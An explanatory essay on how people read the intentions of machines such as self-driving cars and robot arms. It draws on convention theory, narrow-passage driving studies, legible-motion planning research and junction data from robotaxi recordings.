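# Legibility of AI agents to people who expect a human counterpart

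## What people assume about the other party

People who share a road, a shipping lane or a market with strangers can seldom ask them what they are about to do. They infer it from how the other party moves, waits or answers, using habits formed by dealing with other people. Some of these strangers are now machines, such as self-driving cars, crewless ships, trading programs and AI agents. AI agents are AI systems, usually built on language models, that take actions for a user or a company as well as answering questions. A machine's legibility is how quickly and confidently the people it meets can tell what it is trying to do.

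The simplest case of the problem is two drivers meeting where parked cars leave room for only one vehicle and neither driver has right of way. They can't both go at once, but either could go first, and both would get through within seconds. Each driver has to guess what the other will do. *Defining interactions* (Markkula, Madigan and colleagues, 2020) calls this a space-sharing conflict, meaning a situation in which an observer can reasonably infer that at least two road users intend to be in the same place at the same time. The definition is based on what an observer can infer because drivers have nothing better to act on.

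### The passage as a game

Game theory, the mathematical study of choices whose results depend on other people's choices, represents the scene as a table. Each cell lists driver A's payoff first, then driver B's. The illustrative payoffs are 2 for going first, 1 for waiting and then going, and 0 for a blocked road.

| | B goes | B waits |
|---|---|---|
| **A goes** | 0, 0 | 2, 1 |
| **A waits** | 1, 2 | 0, 0 |

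A crash would justify a large negative number in the top left cell, but the structure would stay the same. In two of the cells, one driver goes and the other waits. Each of these combinations is an equilibrium, meaning that neither driver can do better by changing only their own choice. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Convention* (2007) gives the same pattern of payoffs for two people whose phone call has dropped and who would each rather the other paid to call back.

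In *Convention* (1969), the philosopher David Lewis called equilibria like these coordination equilibria. If A goes and B waits, a different choice by either one alone would leave both worse off, so neither has reason to wish that the other had acted differently. Lewis called a situation a coordination problem when the parties' interests mostly coincide and it has at least two clear-cut equilibria of this sort. The game of Chicken looks similar, but its equilibria lack this feature, because the player who backs down would have gained if the other had backed down too. At the passage, the one who waits would gain nothing if the other also waited, because neither would move.

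Software can also make wrong assumptions about what the other party will do. *Generating Comfortable, Safe and Comprehensible Trajectories for Automated Vehicles in Mixed Traffic* (2018) describes two automated cars that each predicted the other would hold its speed. Both stopped before a narrowing in the road and stayed there, although the paper notes that the situation seems obvious to humans. Once the planning software accounted for each car's effect on the other, both got through.

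### Convention

People escape the deadlock because their expectations about each other fit together. In Lewis's example of a dropped call, I ring back because I expect you to wait, and you wait because you expect me to ring. Such expectations can come from an agreement, or from salience, where one solution stands out and each person expects the other to notice it. The most common source is precedent. Each person expects the other to repeat what worked last time, and repeating it adds another precedent.

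Lewis had watched this happen in Oberlin, Ohio, where he grew up. The telephone system there used to cut off local calls after three minutes, and residents soon settled on having the original caller ring back while the other person waited. Newcomers heard about the practice or learned it by trial, and it lasted for a decade or so, until the cut-offs stopped. A rule that the older person should ring back would have worked almost as well.

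Lewis's definition generalises from such cases. Roughly, a convention is a regular way of acting that each person follows because they expect the others to follow it. More precisely, a regularity in how the members of a population act in a recurring situation is a convention when everyone conforms to it, everyone expects everyone else to, and they have roughly the same preferences about the possible combinations of actions. Each must also prefer that everyone conform if at least all but one do, and there must be another, incompatible regularity that they would prefer everyone to follow if at least all but one followed it. All of this has to be common knowledge, meaning that everyone knows it, knows that everyone knows it, and so on. Lewis later allowed for exceptions. *Convention for One Thought* (2026) describes his account as arguably still the received view in philosophy.

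How confident a person must be about the other's choice before acting on it depends on the stakes. Lewis calculated that if matching the other person's choice has a payoff of 1 and failing to match has a payoff of 0, anything above even odds is reason enough to act. In another of his examples, acting on a correct guess yields 3 and acting on a wrong one yields −26, while the cautious alternative yields 1 at best and 0 at worst. In that case, a person needs to be more than 90% sure.

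Lewis explained drivers' confidence in strangers with the example of an oncoming car. He had driven all over the United States and seen people keep to the right. He could infer that almost everyone there does so, and that the oncoming driver had mostly seen the same thing, even if they had never seen any of the same cars. The inference depends on a shared history and on being able to put oneself in the other driver's place, which for Lewis meant knowing what the other believes and wants and assuming he is at least a little rational. Even precedent needs something in common, since any past case resembles the present one in countless ways, and people can follow it only because they tend to notice the same resemblances.

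None of this is safe to assume about software. In *A Real Bottleneck Scenario with a Wizard of Oz Automated Vehicle*, Şahin Ippoliti, Daudrich and colleagues (2023) put a self-driving car with nobody inside at the far end of the narrow passage and ask who will take priority, and why. The driver facing that car can still make Lewis's inference, but its premises may be false.

Philosophers have disputed nearly every clause of Lewis's definition of convention, and two of the objections described in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy are relevant to machines. Tyler Burge denied that people need to know that an alternative exists. He imagined an isolated society whose members speak their language by convention even though they believe no other language is possible. If Burge is right, a driver can follow a local custom without seeing it as a custom, and so has little reason to wonder whether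 the other car follows it too. Margaret Gilbert objected that conventions concern what people should do, which Lewis had left out. Lewis had anticipated this objection and argued that conventions tend to become norms, because someone who breaks one acts against what others expect and prefer, and they respond with punishment, reproach or distrust. Gilbert replied that a tendency is not enough to make the norm part of what a convention is. Both accounts describe pressure that people put on each other, which a car with no one in it does not exert.

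### Signalling by ordinary action

Drivers know from convention what to expect in general, but they watch the car to find out what a particular driver is doing. Schuler, Quante and colleagues (2022), in *Communication Between Drivers in a Road Bottleneck Scenario*, filmed a street in Braunschweig, Germany, where extended pavements narrow the roadway by almost two metres and neither direction has priority. In 100 encounters they counted 838 signals. All but five were movements of the car, such as slowing, holding speed, pulling to the side or moving to the middle. The five were hand gestures, three of them apparently thanks, given after the cars had passed. In 77% of the encounters, the driver who went second made the first change, and most first changes came while the car was 20 to 30 metres from the passage. Of the drivers who went first, 42% kept driving without changing anything.

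Earlier observations in Germany had pointed to an informal rule of first come, first served. In Braunschweig, the driver who arrived second went first in 60% of the encounters. Schuler and colleagues suspect that drivers may have slowed for a side road north of the passage, in case they had to give way to traffic from the right. If so, some drivers gave up their turn by accident, because the oncoming driver took their braking as an invitation to go first. Markkula and colleagues allow for this in their definitions, which count a movement as a signal if it gives information about where a road user intends to go, whether or not the road user meant to give it.

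Drivers mostly agree on what another vehicle's movements mean, except when it slows without stopping. Youssef, Plant and Waterson surveyed 243 drivers in the United Kingdom for *Narrow Passage Interactions*. Of these, 84% read pulling in as giving way, 81% read stopping the same way, and 82% read holding speed as not giving way. Only 48% read slowing without stopping as giving way, yet any cautious vehicle slows first. Drivers agreed most about a flash of the headlights, which 93% read as "after you". The British Highway Code tells drivers to flash only to let others know that they are there, so a machine that had learned only the written rule would get this signal wrong.

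People also draw conclusions from pauses in conversation. *Timing in turn-taking and its implications for processing models of language* reproduces a telephone call in which a man asks whether someone will be in the office on Monday, hears two seconds of silence, and answers himself: "Probably not." Bögels, Kendrick and Levinson (2015), in *Never Say No … How the Brain Interprets the Pregnant Pause in Conversation*, tested how early listeners draw such conclusions. They took invitations, requests, offers and proposals from recorded Dutch phone calls and added a gap of either 0.3 seconds or one second, followed by a "yes" or a "no". Using electrodes, they measured the N400 in 32 listeners, a brain response that peaks about 0.4 seconds after a word begins and is larger when the word fits its context badly. After the short gap, "no" produced a larger N400 than "yes". After the long gap, this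 difference disappeared. A late "yes" did not become surprising, so the effect is narrower than the common belief that silence means no. But in other experiments that Bögels and colleagues review, listeners judged people who agreed after a longer silence to be less willing.

People often attribute a delay to the other person even when a machine has caused it. *Whose turn is it anyway?*, a study of video calls, found that speakers treated silences added by the connection as the other person failing to respond. They repeated the question, reworded it as though a refusal were coming, or prompted for an answer. People on video calls know that there is a network between them, but that knowledge seems to make little difference in the moment.

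Part of the reason is surely that the evidence looks the same, as when a car slows down and a pedestrian can't tell from the movement whether a person or a computer is braking. Listeners also react to an ill-fitting answer within half a second, which leaves them little time to ask what caused the delay. Even someone who does stop to think "this is a machine" may have no better interpretation than the usual one. Markkula and colleagues reviewed the studies available by 2020 and concluded that pedestrians interpret the intentions of automated vehicles in ways not vastly different from how they interpret those of ordinary vehicles. Most people had never encountered an automated vehicle by then, so this may change with experience.

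### Legible and predictable

Roboticists distinguish two properties that people treat as one in everyday speech, and they have formulas for both. Behaviour is *legible* if an observer can quickly and confidently infer the actor's goal from it, and *predictable* if it matches what an observer who already knows the goal would expect.

A driver might decide to give way at the passage and tell her passenger so. The passenger then expects her to drive on normally and brake gently near the end, because that wastes the least time. If she does, her driving is predictable to the passenger, but the oncoming driver sees a car holding its speed, which most of the British drivers in the survey took to mean that it was not going to give way. If she instead pulls in to the kerb forty metres early, the oncoming driver understands at once, but the passenger wonders why they have stopped so far back.

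How much an agent should do to show its intentions depends on how ambiguous the situation is. *Optimal Behavior Planning for Implicit Communication using a Probabilistic Vehicle-Pedestrian Interaction Model*, a 2025 modelling paper, examines this for a car approaching a pedestrian who may want to cross. When the time gap was fairly small and the situation ambiguous, the pedestrian was likely to step out only if the car yielded in a pronounced way. With longer gaps, less pronounced yielding was enough, and with very long gaps the car needed to do nothing extra because the pedestrian would probably have crossed anyway.

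### Three ways it goes wrong

People can misread why an automated vehicle does something, as when it slows because a sensor has lost sight of an object and an oncoming driver takes this for courtesy. Such errors are already dangerous between human drivers. Markkula and colleagues cite research that identified one driver's assumption that another would yield as a key factor in fatal crashes at intersections. They expect automated vehicles to cause crashes when they behave unexpectedly, and congestion and frustration when they are too cautious.

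**People exploit the machine.** Exploitation here means taking an advantage from a machine's reliable concessions that one would not take, or could not get, from a person. In the payoff table, if B is certain to wait, A collects 2 every time by going, and nothing obliges A to take turns. Youssef and colleagues asked drivers how likely they were to give way to an oncoming vehicle. The median answer was "very likely" for a family car and "likely" for a self-driving one. Self-driving vehicles were also among those the drivers were least inclined to let through, along with sports cars, SUVs and taxis. Youssef and colleagues suggest that people expect self-driving vehicles to drive conservatively and therefore give way. The shift is modest and comes from a questionnaire, but it shows that some people hold this expectation before they have had any chance to test it.

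**People mistake the AI agent for a person.** This differs from misreading its behavior, because they can make this mistake even when they predict everything the agent does. Someone haggling with an AI agent by message may foresee each of its offers and still soften their own out of sympathy for a clerk who does not exist. They are wrong about who is there, and therefore about what they owe the other party and what that party could hold against them later.

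A remedy for one of these failures can make another worse. If engineers prevent misreading by making a self-driving car slow early and pull well in, oncoming drivers know sooner and with more confidence that it will wait, so they can take the passage every time. The engineers could have the car press forward now and then so that nobody can count on it to wait, but people would then find it harder to learn to read the car, and a wrong guess can end in a collision. Disclosure, which means telling people by words, a mark or a light that they are dealing with a machine, prevents mistaken identity, but the words "self-driving" in a questionnaire were enough to make British drivers less willing to give way. In conversation, an AI agent that says yes quickly and no after a pause is easy to follow because its timing means what a person's would, but this also makes the agent easier to mistake for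 a person.

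## The robot arm that shows which object it will take

The distinction between legible and predictable behaviour comes from a problem in robotics. A robot and a person are clearing a table together. The robot reaches towards two objects that stand close to each other, and the person wants to know which one it will take, early enough to pick up the other. Dragan, Lee and Srinivasa (2013), in *Legibility and Predictability of Robot Motion*, argued that legibility and predictability are separate properties that often conflict, and defined both mathematically. Several research groups had previously assumed that a robot moving in the expected way would also make its intentions clear. Dragan and Srinivasa (2014), in *Integrating human observer inferences into robot motion planning*, combined the definitions with a method for planning an arm's path and reported tests on several hundred people.

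### From motion to goal, and from goal to motion

The arm's motion is legible if someone watching can infer the goal from it, and predictable if it is the motion they would expect when they already know the goal.

Both inferences depend on the principle of rational action, which holds that people expect anyone with a goal to pursue it efficiently. Infants show surprise when an action is not a sensible way to reach its goal, and psychologists have found that infants apply the principle to robots too.

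To measure efficiency, Dragan and Srinivasa give each path a cost, C, which is lower for more efficient paths. In their main examples it is half the square of the hand's speed, added up over the whole reach:

C = ½ ∫ speed² dt

A path with cost C has a predictability score of exp(−C), so the path with the lowest cost is the most predictable. Under this cost function, that path is a straight line at constant speed.

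The inference from motion to goal takes more work. The observer has seen the hand travel from its start, S, to some point, Q, and considers each object, G, that it might be reaching for. Bayes' rule, the standard formula for updating a belief on new evidence, gives the probability of each:

P(G | path so far) ∝ P(G) × exp(−C(S to Q) − V(Q to G)) ÷ exp(−V(S to G))

V is the lowest cost of any path between two points, and P(G) is how likely the observer thought G was before the hand moved. ∝ means the results must be scaled to add up to 1. The formula compares the cost of reaching G by way of the path seen so far with the cost of going to G directly. An object is probable if the path so far is an efficient way to reach it. The model allows inefficient paths but treats them as exponentially less likely.

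The legibility score is an average, over the whole reach, of the probability that the observer gives to the true goal, G*:

Legibility = ∫ P(G* | path up to time t) f(t) dt ÷ ∫ f(t) dt

The weight f(t) makes early moments count for more. A typical choice is T − t, where T is the duration of the reach. This weight falls steadily to zero at the end, when the hand is at the object and the target is obvious.

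### Two cups

Suppose that two cups stand 20 cm apart and the robot's hand starts 30 cm back from the midpoint between them. The robot will take the right-hand cup, but the observer at first thinks both equally likely. On the straight path, the hand moves to the cup at a steady speed. On the bowed path, it moves forward at the same rate, but its distance to the right, in units of 10 cm, is 4t − 3t², where t is the fraction of the reach's duration that has passed. This takes the hand about 3 cm farther right than the cup before it curves back.

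| | Straight path | Bowed path |
|---|---|---|
| Position after one third of the time | 3.3 cm right, 10 cm forward | 10 cm right, 10 cm forward |
| Cheapest finish at the right cup | 3.33 | 3.00 |
| Cheapest finish at the left cup | 4.33 | 6.00 |
| **Probability of the right cup at that moment** | **73%** | **95%** |
| Legibility score for the whole reach | 0.73 | 0.86 |
| Total cost | 5.0 | 6.5 |

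A third of the way along the straight path, the hand could still reach either cup at a similar cost. On the bowed path, reaching the left cup would cost twice as much as reaching the right one, so the observer is nearly certain that the hand is going to the right cup. The bowed path's total cost is 30% higher. Smaller units of distance produce larger costs and make the observer more confident, but the bowed path makes the target clearer in any unit.

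With the cups placed like this, the formula gives odds of e raised to the power 2x/(1 − t) in favour of the right cup, where x is the hand's distance to the right of the midline. Moving the hand further right at any moment therefore makes the right cup more probable, and the score gives this the most weight near the start. Since the hand still has to end at the cup, the path swings out early and comes back. Navigators at sea do something similar when they make one large course change that another ship's crew can easily see. In her doctoral thesis, *Legible Robot Motion Planning*, Dragan points out that exaggeration is one of the twelve principles of animation taught at Disney, and that nobody had programmed it into the robot.

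The planner starts from the straight path and changes it in small steps, each of which raises the score. The closer together the objects are, the more the path needs to curve. If the robot is reaching for the middle of three objects in a row, the straight path is already the most legible, because a curve to either side would suggest that it was reaching for a neighbouring object. If there is an obstacle nearby, the planner may send the hand closer to it than people expect to make clear which of two objects the robot is reaching for, which is a reason not to maximise legibility alone.

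The formula also has a flaw. The cost of the motion so far, C(S to Q), is the same whichever cup the hand is heading for, so it cancels out when the observer compares the cups. The model observer therefore evaluates only which cup the motion favours, not whether the arm is reaching for a cup at all, however absurd the detour. Without a constraint, the planner can keep widening the bow indefinitely.

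### What viewers inferred

Dragan and Srinivasa recruited 432 people in the United States through Amazon's Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small paid tasks. They made slow videos in which a moving dot, a two-armed robot called HERB, or a person reached for one of two nearby objects, with a predictable and a legible version of each reach. They cropped out the person's head so that viewers could not follow the eyes.

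To test legibility, Dragan and Srinivasa asked viewers to stop the video as soon as they knew the goal. Faster correct answers scored higher, and wrong answers scored zero. The legible paths averaged 6.75 and the predictable ones 5.73, while random guessing at random moments would have averaged 2.5. The difference was statistically significant but small, with the type of path accounting for about 2% of the variation in scores. The difference was clearer for the dot and for HERB than for the human. The researchers suspect that people have such firm expectations of human movement that even a slightly odd reach makes them less sure of its goal.

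To test predictability, Dragan and Srinivasa asked other viewers to draw the path they expected, then watch a video and rate how well it matched. Viewers of the dot and of the human mostly expected a straight line. Viewers of HERB did not, and found the bowed path at least as predictable as the straight one. When the researchers asked five more people what they expected HERB to do, they got five different answers. One thought its hand was so big that it would knock over the other object if it reached straight ahead. Another expected it to move one joint at a time, and a third thought it might push against the other object as a prop.

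This is a serious difficulty for the theory, since every formula in it contains the cost function that the observer is assumed to have in mind. People share a fairly good idea of what an efficient human reach looks like, but they had no shared idea of what was efficient for HERB. To be predictable, a robot may have to learn what each observer expects.

### How far to exaggerate

In *Generating Legible Motion*, Dragan and Srinivasa (2013) kept the path from bowing ever further outward by capping its cost, C. The planner can make the path as legible as possible, provided that C stays below a limit, β. They call the permitted range a *trust region* because they trust their model of the observer within it.

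To find where the range ends, they generated paths for the dot with β at 10, 20, 40, 80, 160 and 320, along with the straight path. Each viewer watched one path and stopped it once they knew the goal. Of 320 people recruited, 297 gave usable answers. Every path with β of 20 or more was significantly more legible than the straight one. The effect was much larger this time, with β accounting for about a fifth of the variation. Scores peaked at 40 and, contrary to the prediction, did not fall significantly beyond that.

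The individual answers suggested why. At high values of β, people either stopped the video almost at once or waited until the end, so the measure gave no information about the time in between. In a follow-up with 90 people, Dragan and Srinivasa showed the first half of a path and asked viewers to guess the target, rate their confidence and say whether they thought the dot was heading for neither object. People were more accurate and more confident at β = 40 than on the straight path or at β = 320. Viewers of the most extreme path were much more inclined to believe that the dot was going to neither object, a possibility that the formula leaves out.

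The experiments support a limit, but the evidence that people get confused beyond it comes from the smaller follow-up and a single very wide path. The value of 40 comes from one dot and one layout. Dragan and Srinivasa list how to find the right β for a new situation as an unsolved problem.

In *Effects of Robot Motion on Human-Robot Collaboration*, Dragan, Bauman and colleagues had people share a physical task with a robot instead of guessing from videos. They compared legible and predictable motion with functional motion, which only has to reach the goal without hitting anything. The work was most efficient and fluent with legible motion and least with functional motion, but changing from functional to predictable motion made more difference than changing from predictable to legible. A designer whose robot moves in strange ways would therefore gain more by straightening its paths than by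 curving them to show the goal.

### Straight paths, slower reaches and a change of grip

Other researchers have doubted whether the bow in the arm's path is needed, or whether people bow their own reaches. In *Communicative Cues for Reach-to-Grasp Motions*, Kebüde, Eteke and colleagues (2018) filmed 14 people reaching for one of two bottles 5 cm apart. In one condition, the experimenter across the table worked on his laptop. In the other, he watched, and participants had to show him which bottle they wanted through their movement alone.

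People hardly exaggerated the path of their reach. An earlier study of the same kind had measured deviations of at most 1.6 cm, too small for Kebüde and colleagues to see on video. Larger ones appeared only in a few awkward layouts. Instead, people took longer over the reach (750 milliseconds against 650) and opened the hand to its widest earlier, 59% of the way through instead of 71%. Many also changed their grip, for example by taking the farther bottle from above. No one reported changing when they opened their hand. The people who made large bows were pilot participants who already knew the research on legible robots.

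Kebüde and colleagues then gave these cues to a simulated arm and asked 30 people to guess its target as early as they could. Each guess was scored by the share of the video the viewer needed, and a wrong guess counted as the whole video, so lower scores were better. The average score was 0.53 with no cue and rose to 0.63 with exaggeration alone. It fell to 0.46 with a slower reach and a change of grip, and was lowest, at 0.44, with all four cues together.

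These results don't refute the earlier ones. The simulated arm copied its bow from one participant instead of computing it from the legibility score, and viewers saw it from a single angle on a flat screen, where depth is hard to judge. The score also favours slow reaches, which give viewers more time to think at every point along the path. The study does show that a bow can mislead when it is the only cue.

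Kebüde and colleagues also cite a study in which straight motions expressed intent better than curved ones. *Evaluating intent-expressive robot arm motion* (Bodden, Rakita and colleagues, 2016) compared the competing designs and, in Kebüde and colleagues' summary, found that simple, straight motions could be as expressive as curved ones, depending on how humanlike the robot was. This fits the trouble with HERB, since a straight path can only be informative to people who expect that robot to move straight.

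### Where the observer is standing

The original score assumes an observer who knows the hand's exact position at every moment. Nikolaidis, Dragan and Srinivasa dropped this assumption in *Viewpoint-Based Legibility Optimization*. To someone sitting beside the robot, a curve to the right runs along the line of sight, so it is hard to see. Their planner projects each path onto the flat image that the observer sees and calculates the score from that projection. From the side, the farther of two bottles appears higher in the image, so the arm swings upwards to show that it will take that one.

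Nikolaidis and colleagues tested this with a simulated arm seen from two angles, using 278 responses from online viewers. Viewers guessed the goal correctly 20% of the time when the planner ignored their viewpoint and 44% when it allowed for it. The researchers concluded that from some angles an arm's motion may not be enough to show its goal, and suggested moving the robot's head and torso as well. In a related test with a moving dot, several viewers took the dot's rise to mean that it was heading for the farther bottle, so when it came down towards the other one at the end, they thought it was changing its mind.

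Objects can also block the observer's view of the arm. The arm's motion can't affect the observer's inference while it is hidden, so the planner sends it straight through the hidden stretch and makes any permitted detour where people can see it. *Observer-Aware Legibility for Social Navigation*, by Taylor, Mamantov and Admoni, applies the same idea to robot waiters, whose customers see only what is in front of them. Its planner tries to keep the robot in a customer's field of view while the robot shows which table it is heading for.

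### Legible to one observer, obscure to another

Dragan had already reversed the formula in her thesis to produce deceptive motion, by making a false goal look probable. *From Legible to Inscrutable Trajectories* (Yammanuru, Lusardi and colleagues, 2026) describes a planner for a robot with several observers, some of whom should know where it is going and some of whom should not. Each observer has a region they can see and a score from −1 (hostile) to 1 (friendly). The planner tries to maximise legibility for friendly observers and illegibility, defined as 1 minus legibility, for hostile ones, counting only what each can see.

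The arm can deal with a hostile observer by heading for a decoy and turning late, or by keeping out of sight. In one simulated layout, a friendly and a hostile observer had partly overlapping views, and the straight path scored 0.44 for both. The decoy path raised the friendly observer's score to 0.54 and cut the hostile one's to 0.29. A path that stayed out of the hostile observer's view also scored 0.54 for the friendly observer, and 0 for the hostile one. The zero overstates the method's success, because the formula gives the true goal no probability if an observer has seen nothing, whereas a real observer could still guess.

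The planner can't make its goal clearer to one observer than to the other if both see the same stretch of path and reason in the same way. In another layout, a mildly hostile observer could see everything a friendly one could, and the planner's compromise left the friendly observer worse off than the straight path would have, at 0.39 against 0.43. Yammanuru and colleagues used no human observers and assumed that observers never learn, though they acknowledge that someone who sees the same trick repeatedly may come to recognise it.

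### Learning to move legibly

Newer planners learn legible motion from examples instead of optimising each path. In *Controlling Intent Expressiveness in Robot Motion with Diffusion Models*, Shi, Grislain and colleagues (2025) use diffusion models, which refine random noise step by step into a usable result. They generated a wide range of curves to each target, scored them for legibility, and trained one model to produce a path with any requested score from −1 (as ambiguous as possible) through 0 (predictable) to 1 (as legible as possible). A second model turns the path into commands for the arm.

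At its top setting, the system roughly matched Legibility Diffuser, an earlier model that produces only highly legible paths. When a simulated arm had to reach one of two blocks, the new system scored 3.88 for keeping away from the wrong block, compared with 3.85 for Legibility Diffuser and 3.05 for a diffusion model with no training in legibility. The adjustable setting is the main advance, because it lets a robot move efficiently when its goal is obvious and exaggerate its movements when it isn't. *Encoding Predictability and Legibility for Style-Conditioned Diffusion Policy* (2026) also describes a single model that can produce either a predictable or a legible style on request. *Probabilistic Plan Legibility with Off-the-shelf Planners* (2026) extends the idea from the path of an arm to whole plans, where the order of a robot's actions can reveal its goal.

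Shi and colleagues had no human participants. Their score is a simplified variant of the 2013 formula that uses only the hand's position, not its speed. A robot can now reliably produce motion with a given score, but whether people understand that motion better still depends on how well the score describes the way they interpret it.

### Showing people what they need to know

Two studies from 2026 did involve people, and both changed what the motion is supposed to reveal. In *Legible Shared Autonomy*, Liu, Li and colleagues (2026) study robot arms for people with motor impairments. The user steers with a joystick or game controller, and the robot guesses which object the user wants and helps to reach it. The robot has no goal of its own, so its motion is supposed to show the user what it has guessed. When two objects are close together, users can't tell from ordinary assistance which one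 the robot has guessed, so they keep steering even when it is right.

At each moment, Liu and colleagues' robot scores each possible move by how many times as likely a user would be to make it when heading for the guessed object as when heading for the most easily confused alternative. The robot weighs this score against progress towards the object. In a simulation, 20 participants answered questions at the halfway point of each trial. With ordinary assistance, they said that the robot had understood them in 38% of trials, and they correctly named the object it had guessed in 54%. With a moderate weight on legibility, both figures rose to 96%, and doubling the weight raised them to 99%. Some participants found the stronger version too assertive, and ratings of how well they had worked with the robot stopped improving.

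In a test with a real arm and 15 participants, legible assistance reduced steering effort by 27%, but the average reach took 11.1 seconds instead of 9.9. Liu and colleagues did not test what happens when the robot is confident and wrong. They warn that legible motion could make such a mistake harder to override, although it could also make the mistake easier to notice.

Goyal, Stratton and Mavrogiannis (2026), in *Intent Representation and Human Distraction Modulate the Effects of Legible Robot Motion*, had 45 people walk back and forth along a two-metre-wide hallway while a robot came the other way. They compared motion that revealed the robot's destination with motion that revealed which side it would pass on. From the recorded paths, they calculated how long before the closest approach the person and robot were already on course to pass at a comfortable distance.

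| What the robot's motion revealed | Comfortable passing settled, seconds before closest approach | Rated competence (1 to 9) |
|---|---|---|
| Destination | 0.08 | 4.62 |
| Nothing in particular | 0.28 | 5.05 |
| Passing side, chosen at random | 1.22 | 5.05 |
| Passing side, adapted to the person | 1.16 | 5.66 |
| Passing side, adapted by a second method | 1.63 | 5.75 |

Revealing the destination was no better than revealing nothing. In a hallway everyone can see where the robot is going, so the most legible path to the far end is the straight one, which leads into the person walking towards it. Pedestrians needed to know which side the robot would pass on. There was something like a convention for this, since 69% of all encounters ended with the two passing on the same side. But a clear enough signal partly made up for breaking the convention. The robot that picked a side at random followed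 it only about half the time, yet people settled the encounter sooner with that robot than with robots that gave no signal and mostly ended up on the usual side.

The adaptive robots did best overall, but legibility may not be the whole reason. They responded to the person's movement and also did more of the avoiding. Goyal and colleagues accept that they can't fully separate the effect of being easy to read from the effect of getting out of the way. The five versions did not differ significantly in how strongly participants agreed that they could quickly tell where the robot wanted to go.

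A second group of 45 walked the same hallway while listening to a recording and answering questions on a phone. The adaptive robots still settled encounters earlier, at 1.78 and 2.35 seconds before the closest approach, compared with 0.81 for the robot that gave no signal. But these participants rated all the robots about the same. People seem to respond to legible motion even when they are too distracted to notice that one robot is easier to deal with than another.

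### Observers who think they are watching a person

None of these experiments tested people who mistook a machine for a human. Participants watched something they knew to be a robot or a dot, walked towards a robot, or steered one. Many also had information that a passer-by would lack. Viewers of the reaching videos knew that there were two possible targets and had been asked to guess between them. Kebüde and colleagues told their viewers that the robot would not try to mislead them.

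The nearest thing to evidence is the human reach in Dragan and Srinivasa's first experiment, where viewers knew they were watching a person and the exaggerated path helped them least. If that result carries over to a machine that people take for a human, the machine may have less room to exaggerate before its behaviour seems strange. This is more of a concern for a self-driving car, which can look much like any other car from across a junction, than for a robot arm, which people are unlikely to mistake for a human one.

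## Self-driving cars at junctions without signals

When two cars reach a crossroads without traffic lights at about the same moment, the law usually sets which goes first. Under New York's driver's manual, the driver on the left should give way to the one on the right, but few drivers seem to follow this rule. In *Socially Adaptive Autonomous Vehicles*, Yang, Chang and colleagues (2025) asked 50 New Yorkers how they decide whether to give way, and only four mentioned the rule. Forty-six named the order of arrival, 36 the direction the other car was going to turn, and 30 its speed.

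Most of the drivers also believed that a car going straight has priority over one turning left, whichever road it comes from. This is not the law either, but it works as a convention as long as other drivers believe it too. A self-driving car that follows the manual would sometimes break this convention. If it comes from the right and wants to turn left, it has priority under the manual, but the driver going straight on the other road expects it to wait.

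### Judging the gap

Drivers also have to judge whether a space in traffic is big enough to enter. Traffic engineers call this decision gap acceptance, and the smallest space a driver will take is the critical gap. The written rules are little help. In *Automated Vehicles and Roadmanship*, Peng, Zhu and Lenneman (2022) point out that these rules often amount to yielding to oncoming traffic and going when it is safe. To find out what drivers actually do, the researchers used neural networks to locate cars in footage from public traffic cameras. They collected more than 22,000 accepted and rejected gaps at a roundabout and more than 5,000 at a left turn in Jackson, Wyoming, where a flashing yellow light leaves the decision to the driver.

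In Jackson, the distance to the oncoming car predicted 89.8% of drivers' decisions correctly, compared with 83.3% for the time before it arrived. Researchers had commonly assumed that drivers rely on time. Peng and colleagues suspect that drivers find it hard to judge the speed of a car coming straight at them, because they only see it getting larger. At roundabouts, where the other car moves across the driver's field of view, time predicted the decisions as well as distance did.

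The result for left turns comes from a single intersection. If it holds elsewhere, accurate sensors could make a car harder for people to read. Suppose one oncoming car is 60 metres away, travelling at 20 metres per second, and another is 40 metres away, travelling at 8. The first will arrive in three seconds and the second in five. A driver who judges by distance would sooner turn in front of the first car, while software that uses arrival time would pick the second. The software's choice is safer, but to people watching, the car might look timid when it waits for the first car and reckless when it turns in front of the second.

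Drivers who were still creeping forward when they reached the waiting line tended to take shorter gaps than those who had stopped, so creeping is a fair sign that a driver means to go. Neither snow nor the time a driver had already waited at the flashing light made a noticeable difference.

Peng and colleagues report two common complaints about self-driving cars in Phoenix and San Francisco. The cars took too long over left turns, and sometimes they began to move into a safe gap and then braked hard. Both behaviors could mislead other drivers. An oncoming driver may interpret a long wait as an offer to go first, and a driver behind a car that has begun its turn expects it to finish.

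One proposal is to collect enough human driving data to make a self-driving car's decisions statistically indistinguishable from those of local drivers. That would make the car easy to read, but it could also reproduce human mistakes, such as misjudging how fast an oncoming car is travelling.

### Waymo's and Lyft's cars at stop signs

Waymo, the robotaxi company owned by Google's parent Alphabet, and the ride-hailing company Lyft have published recordings from their self-driving cars. The cars' sensors tracked the surrounding traffic, so the recordings also show how human drivers deal with each other. In *Automated Vehicles at Unsignalized Intersections*, Rahmani, Calvert and colleagues (2024) searched these recordings for junctions with a stop sign on every approach, where no road has priority.

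Rahmani and colleagues found about 2,600 conflicts, 970 of which involved a self-driving car. They counted a conflict when two cars came from different lanes, their paths crossed or merged, the second reached the shared point within ten seconds of the first leaving it, and at least one changed speed by more than 3 metres per second. An earlier study had used a five-second limit on the gap, which they doubled because self-driving cars merging after a human driver often left more than five seconds.

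Two of their measures matter most here. The gap is the time between the first car leaving the shared point and the second arriving there. The required braking is the deceleration that the second car would need to stop before that point:

required braking = v² ÷ 2d

Here v is the second car's speed and d is its distance from the shared point. Rahmani and colleagues took the highest value during the second car's approach, until the first car had passed. The averages for crossing paths were as follows.

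| Who went first, then second | Gap, Waymo data (s) | Gap, Lyft data (s) | Required braking, Waymo data (m/s²) | Required braking, Lyft data (m/s²) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human, then human | 4.08 | 4.68 | 0.53 | 0.61 |
| Human, then self-driving | 5.33 | 7.35 | 0.39 | 0.65 |
| Self-driving, then human | 3.83 | 3.85 | 0.69 | 0.88 |

When self-driving cars went second, Waymo's left a gap more than a second longer than human drivers did, and Lyft's left one nearly three seconds longer. But when a human driver went second behind a self-driving car, the required braking was higher than between two human drivers. Merging cars showed the same pattern. The minimum time to collision, calculated from the two cars' current speeds, was also shortest when a human followed a self-driving car.

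Rahmani and colleagues call this a paradox because cars that keep larger safety margins can still create unexpected situations for the people around them. They attribute this to human drivers braking late because they can't tell whether the self-driving car is yielding or going. A driver approaching at 6 metres per second needs to brake at 0.6 m/s² to stop from 30 metres away, or at 0.9 m/s² from 20 metres away. The difference in the Lyft data is about as large as the difference between these two rates. Both rates are gentle, since an emergency stop on a dry road reaches about 8 m/s².

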